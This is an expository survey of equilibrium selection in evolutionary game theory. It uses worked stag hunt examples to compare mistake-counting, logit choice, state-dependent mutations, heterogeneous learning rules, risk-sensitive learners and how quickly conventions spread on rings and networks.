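1. For each pair of conventions, find the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population from one to the other. Young calls this number the resistance of the move.
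2. Pick a convention as the root. Draw one arrow out of every other convention, so that following the arrows from any of them leads to the root. This is called a tree.
3. Add up the resistances of the arrows, and find the tree with the lowest total for that root.
4. Repeat for every convention. The one with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

The method works because of a theorem about random processes with finitely many states. The long-run share of time spent in a state is proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead to it, where each tree contributes the product of the probabilities of its moves. When *e* is small, each product is roughly a constant times *e* to the power of the tree's total resistance. The product for the tree with the lowest total resistance is therefore much larger than the others, so the process spends almost all its time at that tree's root.

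Risk dominance does not always predict the result when there are three actions. Suppose a joint stag hunt yields 7, which makes stag risk dominant against hare. Hunters can also go after deer, and a joint deer hunt yields 4. Stag hunters and deer hunters get in each other's way, so each gets −5 when they meet.

| Payoff to a hunter who chooses | if the other hunts stag | if the other hunts hare | if the other hunts deer |
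|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 7 | 0 | −5 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Deer | −5 | 0 | 4 |

All-stag risk-dominates both all-hare and all-deer. A hunter who deviates alone loses 4 by switching from stag to hare but only 3 by switching from hare to stag, and loses 12 by switching from stag to deer but only 9 by switching from deer to stag.

With eleven hunters, these are the easiest moves between the conventions:

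| From | To | Mistakes needed |
|---|---|---|
| All-stag | All-hare | 4 hunters choose deer |
| All-deer | All-hare | 2 hunters choose stag |
| All-hare | All-stag | 5 hunters choose stag |
| All-hare | All-deer | 9 hunters choose deer |

If everyone is hunting stag and four players choose deer by mistake, the average payoff from stag falls to (7 × 7 − 4 × 5)/11, or about 2.6. Everyone else then prefers hare, which pays 3. If the four had chosen hare instead, stag would still pay about 4.5. It would take seven mistaken choices of hare to make hare the best response.

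The best tree for all-hare has arrows from all-stag and all-deer, with a total of 4 + 2 = 6. The best tree for all-stag goes from all-deer to all-hare and then to all-stag, with a total of 2 + 5 = 7. For all-deer, the lowest total is 4 + 9 = 13. All-hare is therefore stochastically stable, although all-stag gives higher payoffs and risk-dominates it. Deer hunters are rare, but they harm stag hunters so much that a few of them can end a stag convention.

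### Radius and coradius

Drawing trees is laborious when there are many conventions. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…*, found a test that often makes it unnecessary. A convention's radius is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of its basin of attraction. Its coradius is the smallest number of mistakes that can bring the population to the convention from the least favourable starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is the only stochastically stable one.

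*Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (2025) describes the radius as a bound on how persistent a state is and the coradius as a bound on how attractive it is. In one of its examples, it takes seven mistakes to leave one steady state and three to leave another.

All-hare passes Ellison's test in both of our games with eleven hunters. In the running example its radius is 7 and its coradius is 5. In the game with deer, its radius is 5, and its coradius is 4 because all-stag is the harder of the other two conventions to leave.

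An action is 1/2-dominant if it is the best response whenever at least half the population plays it. The test also shows that such an action is stochastically stable however many other actions there are, apart from rounding in small populations. More than half the population must make mistakes before the action stops being the best response, while mistakes by at most half are enough to make it the best response from any other starting point. In the game above, stag is not 1/2-dominant, because its average payoff is only 1 when half the population hunts stag and half hunts deer.

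The test also works when hunters evaluate payoffs differently. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* applies it to learners who care about risk. They score a choice by averaging exp(β × payoff) instead of the payoff itself, so a positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes. With β = 0.5, stag is the best response when more than about 31 percent of the population hunts it. Eleven such hunters need four mistakes to leave all-hare and eight to leave all-stag, so all-stag is now stochastically stable. The hunters' taste for risk causes this reversal by making the all-stag basin wider than the all-hare basin, even before any mistakes occur.

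Ellison's test can be inconclusive, as in the circular game with actions A, B and C. Moving from A to C, from C to B or from B to A takes mistakes by a quarter of the population, so each convention has a radius of one quarter of the population and a coradius of one half. The trees have the same total for all three conventions, so all are stochastically stable, and by symmetry the population spends a third of the time at each. Mistakes therefore don't break the tie, but the population still does better than under Harsanyi and Selten's theory. It earns almost 3 instead of 5/3 because it spends nearly all its time at one convention or another.

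Ellison also refined the coradius to account for intermediate steps. If a population needs three mistakes to get from one convention to a second, and three more to get from there to a third, the ordinary coradius of the third is six. But after the first three mistakes, the population can stay at the second convention until the next three occur. Waiting twice for an event with a chance of about *e*³ takes far less time than waiting once for an event with a chance of about *e*⁶. The modified coradius therefore subtracts the radius of each intermediate convention. If three mistakes are enough to leave the second convention, its radius is three, and the modified coradius of the third is also three. If the third convention had a radius of five, it would pass the modified test but fail the original one.

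### When costly mistakes are less likely

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally likely, no matter how much payoff the player loses. Under logit choice, mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely. A player picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/η), where η measures the noise. Choices are nearly uniform when η is large and almost always optimal when η is close to zero (Sandholm, *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*). The rule has a long history in psychology and economics, and Blume introduced it to the study of learning in populations in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993).

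At η = 1, a hunter whose partner hunts stag mistakenly chooses hare 12 percent of the time, which lowers the hunter's payoff by 2. If the partner hunts hare, the hunter mistakenly chooses stag only 5 percent of the time, because that mistake lowers the payoff by 3.

The long-run shares follow from the potential, which is 2 at all-stag, 3 at all-hare and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two hunters revise one at a time and equally often. While the first hunts stag, the second moves the pair from all-stag to a mismatched state by choosing hare, and back by choosing stag. The second hunter is exp(3/η)/exp(5/η) = exp(−2/η) times as likely to choose hare as stag. Moves in the two directions must balance in the long run, so the mismatched state gets exp(−2/η) times the share of all-stag.

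The exponent is the change in potential, from 2 to 0, divided by the noise. The same holds for every other pair of neighbouring states, so the long-run share of each state is proportional to

exp(potential/η).

At η = 1, the weights are exp(2) = 7.4 for both hunting stag, exp(3) = 20.1 for both hunting hare, and 1 for each of the two mismatches. The hunters therefore hunt hare together 68 percent of the time, hunt stag together 25 percent of the time, and are mismatched 7 percent of the time. At η = 0.5, they hunt hare together 88 percent of the time and stag together 12 percent. As the noise vanishes, the share of time they hunt hare together approaches 100 percent.

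The calculation works because the potential gives every state a single value, so comparing two states through a chain of neighbours gives the same answer whichever chain one takes. Blume proves that moves between neighbouring states balance in this way under logit choice only if the game has a potential. In such games, the population ends up where the potential is highest. In a symmetric coordination game with two actions, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium, because one can set the potential at each equilibrium equal to a player's loss from deviating alone.

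With more players, the selected equilibrium becomes more common relative to the other. Suppose each of eleven hunters compares stag and hare by their average payoffs across pairings with the other ten. The potential is then 11 at all-stag and 16.5 at all-hare. At η = 1, all-hare is exp(5.5) ≈ 245 times as common as all-stag, compared with 2.7 times for two hunters.

Sandholm explains the difference between the two approaches using the width and depth of a basin. Counting mistakes measures only the width, which is the share of people who must make a mistake to leave the basin. Logit choice also takes account of the depth, since a mistake is less likely the more payoff it loses. In a large population, one can add up the payoff losses from the mistakes on the way out. Leaving all-hare means crossing a basin 0.6 wide in which the loss from choosing stag falls steadily from 3 to 0, so the total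 is 0.6 × 3/2 = 0.9. Leaving all-stag means crossing a basin 0.4 wide in which the loss from choosing hare falls steadily from 2 to 0, so the total is 0.4. With two actions, the loss falls at the same rate in both basins, so the wider basin is always deeper and the two methods agree.

With three actions, logit choice and counting mistakes can select different equilibria. The game with deer also has a potential, which is 4 at all-stag, 3 at all-hare and 1 at all-deer. It is 0 when a hare hunter meets either of the other kinds, and −8 when a stag hunter meets a deer hunter. Its maximum is at all-stag, so logit choice selects all-stag, while counting mistakes selected all-hare. The way out of all-stag that took the fewest mistakes was for four hunters to choose deer. At all-stag, choosing deer lowers a hunter's payoff by 12, whereas choosing hare lowers it by only 4. Under logit choice, hunters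 make the larger mistake so rarely that it no longer threatens the stag convention.

Logit choice does not always favour risk dominance either. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) shows that with more than two strategies, the state that logit choice selects need not risk-dominate the others in pairwise comparisons. This can happen only in games without a potential, since in a game with one, the convention with the highest potential risk-dominates every other. Bergin and Lipman proved that any strict equilibrium can be selected if the probability of mistakes can vary freely across states of the population.

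## When the kind of mistake changes the result

In the running example, rare mistakes select all-hare because it takes fewer mistakes to leave all-stag than to leave all-hare. This comparison assumes that mistakes become rare at the same rate whatever the population is doing. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, dropped this assumption and found that mistakes no longer narrow down the outcomes.

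### Mistake rates that depend on the situation

In Bergin and Lipman's example, players get 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If their choices differ, the player who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 4. A player who deviates alone loses 4 at the better equilibrium and 6 at the worse one. The threshold is therefore 6/(4 + 6) = 0.6, as in the stag hunt, and the same argument applies to both games.

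Suppose hunters make mistakes with probability *e* when hare is the best response, and with the smaller probability *e*ᵃ, where *a* is above 1, when stag is the best response. In a population of *N* hunters, leaving all-hare takes about 0.6*N* mistakes, so its probability is roughly *e* to the power 0.6*N*. Leaving all-stag takes 0.4*N* mistakes, but each is rarer, so its probability is roughly *e* to the power 0.4*aN*. All-stag is harder to leave if 0.4*a* is above 0.6, or *a* is above 3/2.

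The eleven hunters need seven mistakes to leave all-hare and five to leave all-stag, so the cut-off for *a* is 7/5. If they make mistakes 1 percent of the time when hare is best and 0.01 percent of the time when stag is best (*a* = 2), all-stag is about a million times as common as all-hare. With a 1 percent rate everywhere, all-hare was 9,801 times as common as all-stag.

Bergin and Lipman give several reasons why mistake rates might differ. If mistakes are experiments, people at the better equilibrium have little reason to make them, since they already earn the highest payoff. People at the worse equilibrium may experiment in the hope of reaching the better one. If mistakes are errors in calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations. If they are pure noise, though, the rates should be equal everywhere. Bergin and Lipman argue that choosing among these views requires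 a model of why people make mistakes.

Their theorem covers any process with finitely many states. It requires that mistakes can eventually take the population from any state to any other, that their effect vanishes smoothly as they become rare, and that the chance of leaving a state depends only on the mistake rate in that state. Under these conditions, every long-run distribution that is possible without mistakes can be obtained by choosing suitable mistake rates and letting them shrink to zero.

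In the stag hunt, a population that never makes mistakes can stay at all-stag or all-hare, so mistake rates that depend on which choice is best can produce any division of time between the two. For eleven hunters to spend 70 percent of the time at all-stag, if the mistake rate is *e* when hare is best, it must be about 0.84 × *e*^1.4 when stag is best.

With two equilibria, the population becomes stuck at all-stag if the mistake rate there falls to zero while the rate at all-hare stays fixed, and stuck at all-hare in the reverse case. The share of time spent at all-stag changes continuously between these extremes, so every division of time between the two equilibria is possible. Bergin and Lipman used a fixed-point theorem to extend the argument to any number of equilibria.

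The standard result still holds if the mistake rates are constant multiples of one another, for example if mistakes in one direction are always nine times as likely as mistakes in the other.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Under logit choice, players make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff, so mistakes are rarer at all-hare than at all-stag. If players instead experimented in search of a better equilibrium, deviations would be more common at all-hare than at all-stag.

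Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, worked out which kinds of noise preserve the risk-dominance result. Let *d* be the payoff advantage of stag over hare, which is negative when hare pays more. In Blume's model, the odds that a hunter who revises chooses stag rather than hare are

exp(*g*(*d*)/η),

where η measures the noise and *g* is a function that never falls as *d* rises. Under logit choice, *g*(*d*) is simply *d*. If all mistakes are equally likely, *g* is 1 when stag pays more and −1 when hare does. Both functions treat the actions alike, in the sense that *g*(−*d*) = −*g*(*d*), so the chance of a mistake depends on its cost and not on which action the hunter takes by mistake. Blume calls this property skew-symmetry and proves that all noise with this property selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in large populations.

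The proof uses the long-run odds of all-stag against all-hare. When one hunter revises at a time, the logarithm of these odds is approximately *N*/η times the average of *g*(*d*) over all shares of stag hunters from 0 to 1. In the running example, *d* = 5*x* − 3, which rises evenly from −3 to 2 as the share *x* rises. The values of *g* for *d* between −2 and 2 cancel out, leaving only the range from −3 to −2. There *g* is negative, so all-hare is more common.

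Bergin and Lipman's example breaks the symmetry. In it, *g* equals *a* when stag has the higher payoff, which is 40 percent of the range, and −1 when hare does. The average of *g* is 0.4*a* − 0.6, which is positive when *a* is above 3/2.

Blume also proves a converse, that for any noise without this symmetry there is a coordination game in which the population selects the equilibrium that is not risk dominant. In such a game, the deviation losses at the two equilibria are nearly equal. Almost all of the range should then cancel, so even a slight asymmetry in the noise decides the outcome.

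Mistakes may also arise because payoffs vary slightly from one decision to the next and people respond to the current payoffs. Blume finds that the risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected as this variation shrinks, unless large fluctuations in favour of one action become negligible compared with those in favour of the other.

### When people follow different rules

Real populations probably contain people who make different kinds of mistakes. Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, found a condition that researchers can check for one person at a time. For all-hare, it compares two situations:

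- A hare hunter sees a share *q* of the others hunting stag.
- A stag hunter sees a share of at least *q* of the others hunting hare.

The condition holds if, as mistakes become rare, the stag hunter's chance of switching shrinks no faster than the hare hunter's.

In the running example, the hare hunter loses 3 − 5*q* by switching, while the stag hunter loses at most 2 − 5*q*. The condition therefore holds for anyone who looks only at their own payoff and is never more likely to make a switch that loses more than one that loses less. This includes people whose mistakes are all equally likely, people who follow logit choice, and people who switch only when the gain exceeds a fixed amount. It does not include the mistakes in Bergin and Lipman's example, which can make a stag hunter less likely to switch than a hare hunter.

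Marcin Peski proved in 2010 that all-hare is stochastically stable if the population's overall behaviour meets this condition. Newton proved that the population meets it if every member's rule does. This holds even if different people follow different rules, one person alternates between rules, or several people revise their strategies at once. The published version of Newton's paper, *Conventions under Heterogeneous Behavioural Rules* (2021), also covers groups that change their strategies together.

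People who care about one another may not meet the condition. If a partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, a hunter gives the partner 4 on average by choosing stag and 1.5 by choosing hare, so concern for the partner favours stag. If hunters value a partner's payoff as much as their own, stag is their best choice once more than 30 percent of the others hunt it, and equally likely mistakes then select all-stag.

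Deliberate deviations can also violate the condition, for example when members of a social class refuse to follow a convention that serves them badly. Newton cites several laboratory studies in which people's deviations seemed partly intentional.

### Copying successful players

Some people copy others who do well instead of working out a best response. For this kind of imitation, Newton's condition requires an action to give a higher payoff than the other both when all players choose the same action and when they choose different ones. Stag meets only the first requirement and hare only the second, so the condition does not determine which equilibrium imitators will select.

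The outcome depends on how many partners each player meets before others judge their success. If everyone plays everyone else, a stag hunter's average payoff depends on the share of stag hunters in the population. Stag hunters look more successful than hare hunters only if more than about 60 percent of players hunt stag, so all-hare is again easier to reach.

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, studied players who meet in random pairs and adopt the action that earned more on average. As mistakes become rare, these players select the equilibrium with the higher payoffs, even when it is not risk dominant.

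Suppose twelve hunters all hunt hare, and then two choose stag by mistake. If those two happen to be paired together, each earns 5 while everyone else earns 3. Stag now has the higher average payoff, so all who revise switch to it, and the group leaves all-hare after only two mistakes.

Leaving all-stag takes four mistakes. If four hunters choose hare by mistake and each meets a stag hunter, four of the remaining eight stag hunters earn nothing and the other four earn 5, so they average 2.5, less than the 3 from hare. With only three mistakes, the average from stag cannot fall below 3.33. In a population of 120, two mistakes are still enough to leave all-hare, but leaving all-stag takes 35.

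The chance of a lucky match does not shrink as mistakes become rarer, so it does not affect the limit, but it does matter when mistakes occur at a fixed rate in a large population. If 1 percent of 10,000 hare hunters try stag by mistake, only about one in a hundred of those who try it will meet another stag hunter, and stag will earn about 0.05 on average. Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* shows that long-run behaviour under random matching depends on population size and the mistake rate. The efficiency result therefore describes small populations with very rare mistakes better than large ones in which mistakes are common.

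*When are efficient conventions selected in networks?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi, 2021) used about 1.12 million computer simulations to study cases between meeting one partner and meeting everyone. Each simulation had 20 to 60 players, who copied the player with the highest payoff among those they could observe and made mistakes at rates between 1 and 10 percent. Players all coordinated on the efficient equilibrium less often when they had more interactions before revising their choices, and more often when they could see the payoffs of more players. How players broke ties and whether they all revised at once made little difference.

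### Abandoning disappointing choices

Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, modelled players whose learning is noisy. From time to time, a player compares their recent average payoff, plus a random shock, with a fixed aspiration. If the total falls short, the player abandons their current action and copies a randomly chosen member of the population, occasionally adopting the opposite action by mistake.

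The number of stag hunters rises when a hare hunter abandons hare and copies a stag hunter, and it falls when the reverse happens. The chances of finding someone to copy cancel out over the whole path from one equilibrium to the other, so the long-run odds depend on how often players abandon each action. A large population selects all-stag if the logarithm of the chance of abandoning stag, averaged over all shares of stag hunters, is lower than the same average for hare.

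The result can depend on how often hunters who earn the highest payoff give up. Suppose the chance of giving up falls in a straight line from 100 percent for a payoff of 0 to 1 percent for a payoff of 5. Hare hunters, who earn 3, then give up 40.6 percent of the time. The average logarithm of the chance of giving up is −0.95 for stag and −0.90 for hare, so the population ends up at all-stag. If hunters who earn 5 instead give up 10 percent of the time, the averages are −0.74 for stag and −0.78 for hare, and the population ends up at all-hare.

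In Binmore and Samuelson's model, the population has to "swim upstream" through a basin of attraction, whereas enough simultaneous mistakes can jump over it. How strongly players are drawn back to the equilibrium therefore matters as well as the width of the basin. When almost everyone hunts stag, stag hunters rarely switch if success satisfies them, so the few hare hunters usually return to stag before others follow them.

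When one equilibrium is both payoff dominant and risk dominant, the learners in Binmore and Samuelson's model always select it. When the two criteria favor different equilibria, the learners may select either one. Binmore and Samuelson also let learning rules compete, and found that the surviving rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium under some conditions, but not all.

Other theorists have let people choose between imitation and best response. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) describes a 2002 model by Juang in which randomly paired people play coordination games. If each person keeps the same rule, the outcome depends on how many people use each rule. If people can switch to any rule in use, they all end up at the efficient equilibrium, and either rule can take over. Either rule can also take over in Ding and colleagues' own model of competing firms, although earlier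 work had suggested that imitators would drive out best responders.

### A taste for risk

Hunters may also evaluate the same payoffs differently, like the learners in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, who average exp(β × payoff). A positive β means a taste for risk and a negative β an aversion to it. If β is positive and a share *x* of the population hunts stag, stag is the better choice when

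*x* exp(5β) + (1 − *x*) > exp(3β).

If β is negative, stag is the better choice when the left side is smaller than the right, because exp(β × payoff) then falls as the payoff rises. In both cases the threshold is

(exp(3β) − 1)/(exp(5β) − 1),

which approaches the usual 0.6 as β approaches zero. It rises to about 0.85 at β = −0.5 and falls below one half when β exceeds about 0.164. Above this value, equally likely mistakes select all-stag in large populations.

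A hunter with β = 0.164 is indifferent between a certain payoff of 3 and a coin toss between 5 and nothing, although the toss is worth only 2.5 on average. This modest taste for risk is enough to reverse the result. The reversal is consistent with the theory of risk dominance, because the hunters behave as if their payoffs were exp(5β), 1 and exp(3β), and stag is risk dominant in the game with those payoffs when β is above 0.164.

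The cut-off for β depends on the kind of mistake. With logit choice, the population selects all-stag only if β exceeds about 0.246. Between the two cut-offs, the stag basin is wider but the hare basin is deeper. A hunter who deviates when all the others make the same choice faces no uncertainty, so taste for risk does not change the loss, which is 3 at all-hare and 2 at all-stag.

Attitudes to risk don't affect selection if the payoff-dominant equilibrium also uses the action with the better worst case. A population then selects it under both kinds of mistake, whatever the value of β. The stag hunt has no such equilibrium, because the stag equilibrium has the higher payoff but hare has the better worst case.

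### Populations with mixed attitudes to risk

In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) studied populations with two groups, one more willing to take risks than the other. Everyone is equally likely to make a mistake, but the groups have different thresholds. The population can then settle into a third stable state, in which the bolder group hunts stag and the more cautious group hunts hare.

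Take 100 hunters, of whom 40 are bold (β = 1) and 60 are cautious (β = −0.5). Bold hunters choose stag when more than about 13 percent of the population does so, and cautious hunters when more than about 85 percent does. If only the bold hunters choose stag, the share is 40 percent, so nobody wants to switch. These are the smallest numbers of mistakes needed to enter and leave this split state:

| From | To | Mistakes needed |
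|---|---|---|
| All-hare | Split | 13 hunters choose stag |
| Split | All-hare | 28 bold hunters choose hare |
| All-stag | Split | 16 hunters choose hare |
| Split | All-stag | 45 cautious hunters choose stag |

The split is easier to enter than to leave on both sides, so it is the only stochastically stable state. For a large population in which a share *p* is bold, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this happens when *p* is strictly between 2*b* and 2*c* − 1, where *b* and *c* are the bold and cautious groups' thresholds. Such a *p* can exist only if the thresholds differ by more than one half.

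When the population splits, bold hunters earn 2 on average and cautious ones earn 3. The overall average is 2.6, compared with 3 if everyone hunts hare and 5 if everyone hunts stag. Every hunter would prefer all-stag, even by their own measure of risk.

Mohammadi and colleagues also calculate how many people a planner would have to make bolder to reach the efficient equilibrium. They have autonomous agents in mind, since designers can train these to take more risks. If the hunters are initially neutral towards risk, the planner must convert more than 20 percent of a large population. The converted hunters readily choose stag, so mistakes by fewer than 40 percent of the population are enough to bring the total choosing stag to 60 percent, while leaving all-stag takes mistakes by 40 percent.

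Making the converted hunters even bolder cannot compensate for converting too few. If the planner raises β to 2 for only 10 percent of the population, those hunters hunt stag while everyone else keeps hunting hare, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.75.

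## How long selection takes, and who meets whom

Rare mistakes make all-hare the most common state in the long run, wherever the population starts. That prediction is of little use if the long run takes longer to arrive than any group of hunters will last.

### Waiting for enough mistakes

Suppose all eleven hunters revise every period, respond to what the whole group did in the previous period, and make a mistake 5 percent of the time. A group at all-stag switches to hare when at least five hunters choose hare by mistake in the same period. The chance of exactly five mistakes is 462 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁶, where 462 is the number of ways to pick the five hunters. Adding the chances of six or more gives about 0.00011, so the average wait is about 9,000 periods. A group at all-hare switches to stag only when at least seven hunters make a mistake in the same period, which happens about once in 4.6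 million periods.

If the group hunts once a day, it will leave all-stag after about 24 years on average and all-hare after about 12,700 years. The waits are far longer in larger groups:

| Hunters | Average wait to leave all-stag | Average wait to leave all-hare |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9,000 periods | 4.6 million periods |
| 21 | 3 million | 590 billion |
| 101 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁵¹ |

With 101 hunters and one period per second, a group in which everyone hunts stag would take about 300 million times the age of the universe to reach the equilibrium the theory selects.

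The wait grows exponentially with group size because leaving all-stag requires about 40 percent of the hunters to make a mistake in the same period, however large the group, and on average only 5 percent do. In a large group the share of mistakes stays close to its average, just as the share of heads does in a long series of coin tosses. Once the group is large, each extra hunter multiplies the wait to leave all-stag by about 1.7 and the wait to leave all-hare by about 3.1.

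Kandori, Mailath and Rob recognised this problem in their own model. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, recounts their example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people regard as inefficient but which has so many users that independent mistakes would not replace it within any reasonable time. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines what people play.

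### A ring of hunters

Ellison also showed that the wait can be short if people deal with only a few others. Suppose the hunters stand in a ring, and all of them hunt only with their two neighbours and make the same choice with both. If one neighbour hunts stag and the other hunts hare, a hunter gets 3 from hare and an average of 2.5 from stag. Hare is therefore the best response unless both neighbours hunt stag.

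Two adjacent hare hunters are enough to convert everyone. Each has the other as a neighbour, so neither wants to switch back. The stag hunters on either side now have a hare-hunting neighbour, so they switch when they next revise their choice. Their neighbours then do the same, and so on around the ring.

Even a single mistake will often start the spread of hare. Suppose hunters revise one at a time in random order, each once per period on average. After one hunter chooses hare by mistake, what happens depends on whether that hunter or one of the two neighbours revises first. The hunter who made the mistake would return to stag, but a neighbour would switch to hare. Each of the three is equally likely to revise first, so the chance that a neighbour does is two in three.

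With eleven hunters and a 5 percent mistake rate, the first adjacent pair of hare hunters appears after about three periods, and hare needs roughly five more to spread around the ring. If the same hunters revised in the same way but responded to the whole group, they would take about 2,200 periods to leave all-stag. Longer rings are no slower, because mistakes start the spread in many places at once. By a rough calculation, half the hunters switch within four or five periods, whether there are a hundred of them or a million.

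The change is also hard to undo, because any two adjacent hare hunters can restore the hare convention. Ending that convention in a ring of 100 therefore takes at least 50 mistakes. Players on a ring reach the same equilibrium as a fully mixed population, but much sooner.

Larger neighbourhoods slow the process. According to Weidenholzer, if each player responds to *k* neighbours on either side, *k* adjacent mistakes can start the spread. The wait is then of the order of 1/*e*ᵏ, where *e* is the mistake rate, and still does not depend on population size.

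On a grid where each hunter has four neighbours, hare is the best response if two of them hunt it, but not if only one does, because stag then pays 3.75. Four hare hunters in a square therefore persist without spreading. If a hunter next to the square chooses hare by mistake, the next hunter along that side has two hare-hunting neighbours and switches to hare too, so the square grows a row at a time. Ellison showed in his later work on the radius and coradius that the wait is of the order of 1/*e*², again whatever the size of the population.

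### What the ring changes besides speed

The kind of mistake affects selection less on a ring than in a fully mixed group. If the chance of a mistake is *e*ᵃ when stag is best and *e* otherwise, a fully mixed group of eleven selects all-stag once *a* exceeds 7/5. On a ring of eleven, leaving all-stag takes one mistake and leaving all-hare takes six, so all-stag is selected only if *a* exceeds 6. This cut-off rises with the size of the ring, which is why Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi argued that the details of the mistakes hardly matter in large local populations.

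The ring also protects a convention against options that nobody would choose on purpose. Suppose a hunter can burn the undergrowth, which gives the burner −200 whatever the partner does. A partner hunting hare gets −100, and a partner hunting stag gets 0. If one of eleven hare hunters burns by mistake, the average payoff from hare falls to −6.4 and the others prefer stag. A single mistake can now end the hare convention, while ending the stag convention still takes five, so a fully mixed group selects all-stag. Kim and Wong used dominated actions of this kind to criticise the standard result. On a ring, only the burner's two neighbours switch to stag, and they return to hare after the burning stops because their other neighbours still hunt hare.

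In games with three actions, a ring and a fully mixed population can select different equilibria. In the earlier game with stag, hare and deer, a mixed group selected all-hare because four players hunting deer by mistake could end the stag convention. On a ring, a hunter with one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare gets 3.5 from stag and 3 from hare, so stag spreads from a single mistake. A deer hunter drives only the two neighbours to hare, and they later return to stag. All-stag is therefore stochastically stable on the ring. Weidenholzer reports a general result by himself and Alós-Ferrer for games with three actions. If players respond to two neighbours and one action risk-dominates each of the others, the ring always selects that action, but this can fail with more actions.

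Ellison's result can reverse, even with two actions, when players copy successful neighbours instead of choosing best responses. Suppose each hunter copies the action of the hunter with the highest payoff up to two places away. If three adjacent hunters choose stag in a ring of hare hunters, the middle one gets 5 and the two at the ends get 2.5. The nearest hare hunters can see the middle one's payoff, so they copy that hunter and stag spreads. A group of hare hunters in a ring of stag hunters shrinks because those at its edge can see stag hunters who get 5.

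### Which networks are fast

Real networks are neither rings nor fully mixed. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, studied how a network's shape affects the time selection takes. In their model, players have two actions and revise one at a time by logit choice, and the noise shrinks towards zero. They found that the time depends mainly on whether the network contains large groups whose members are closely tied to everyone else in the group, rather than on how many partners each person has.

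When people deal only with others who live within a fixed distance, and no area is too crowded, the time needed to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium does not grow exponentially with the population. This is because the risk-dominant action takes hold in one region and spreads outwards. The time does grow exponentially when everyone has the same number of partners, chosen at random from the whole population. With the stag hunt's payoffs, this happens when each person has three or more partners.

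For example, when each hunter has three partners on a random network, two partners of the same hunter are rarely partners with each other. A hunter just outside a cluster of hare hunters therefore usually has only one partner in it. Stag then pays 3.33 on average and hare pays 3, so the hunter keeps hunting stag and the cluster cannot grow.

Small-world networks combine local links with some long ones. Montanari and Saberi place people on a grid and add random links, with fewer at longer distances. If long links are rare enough, the new convention spreads outwards as it does on a grid, and small, tightly connected groups are the last to switch. If long links are common, the wait is exponential again. Diseases, by contrast, spread fastest through well-connected networks, because one infected contact can be enough to infect someone, while a hunter with several partners may switch only after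 more than one of them has.

Even the fast networks in this model can be slow in practice. Kreindler and Young (*Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, 2011) object that when the noise is vanishingly small, it takes extremely long before anyone tries the other action. With a noise level of 0.1, for example, a hunter whose partners all hunt stag chooses hare about once in 500 million decisions.

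### When mistakes are not so rare

Kreindler and Young kept the noise at a positive level and found that selection can be fast even when everyone responds to the whole population. They also used logit choice, and measured noise as the probability that a person chooses the new action when everyone else uses the old one.

By their method, the critical probability for the stag hunt is about 6 percent. Below it, a large population that starts at all-stag settles at a small share of hare hunters and stays there until a rare coincidence of mistakes dislodges it. Above it, no such resting point exists. Mistakes raise the share of hare hunters, which reduces the payoff lost by choosing hare, so more people choose it. If hunters choose hare 8 percent of the time when all others hunt stag, hare hunters become a majority after about ten periods, however large the population. At 5 percent, the wait still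 grows exponentially with population size.

The critical noise level depends on how strongly the payoffs favour the risk-dominant action. Above about 12 percent noise, change is fast however slight the advantage. If the advantage is larger than in the stag hunt, 5 percent can be enough, and Kreindler and Young report waits of about 20 to 50 periods, similar to those in Ellison's local model. They add that a large population changes in the same way if the noise comes from differences in how much people like each action rather than from mistakes, so modest differences in taste can also lead to fast selection.

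Hunters who know little about the population can also change quickly. Suppose each one looks at two randomly chosen others and plays a best response. As on the ring, hare is best if either of the two hunts it. If a share *y* of the population hunts hare, a hunter who revises chooses hare with probability 2*y* − *y*², which is more than *y*. Hare spreads from any positive share without further mistakes, and takes about five periods to grow from 1 percent to half the population. Sandholm proved a general version in 2001.

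Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, studied a ring in which each player responds to both neighbours and to two people picked at random. Hare is the best response if at least two of these four hunt hare. Without mistakes, a few isolated clusters of hare hunters tend to shrink from their edges. With a constant mistake rate *e* above 6.5 percent, the population quickly reaches a state in which more than 1 − 1.5*e* of players hunt hare, and it stays near that state for a long time. At a mistake rate of 7 percent, about nine in ten hunt hare.

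Researchers often do not know the exact network, which may also keep changing. Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks*, showed that the time a new action takes to spread has a limit that does not depend on the network's structure or size, provided that the new action has a sufficiently higher payoff than the old one and people's responses are noisy enough. Their result covers networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks*, proved a limit that holds for any network.

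Most of these results cover only two-by-two coordination games, and Arieli and Young note in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* that it is not known whether they extend to more general games. In simulations from *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025), when players choose best responses, coordination games typically take longer to settle and have fewer equilibrium states than games in which people do better by choosing differently from their neighbours. The average number of links separating two people is a good indicator of how a network will behave, although this can fail in highly regular networks.

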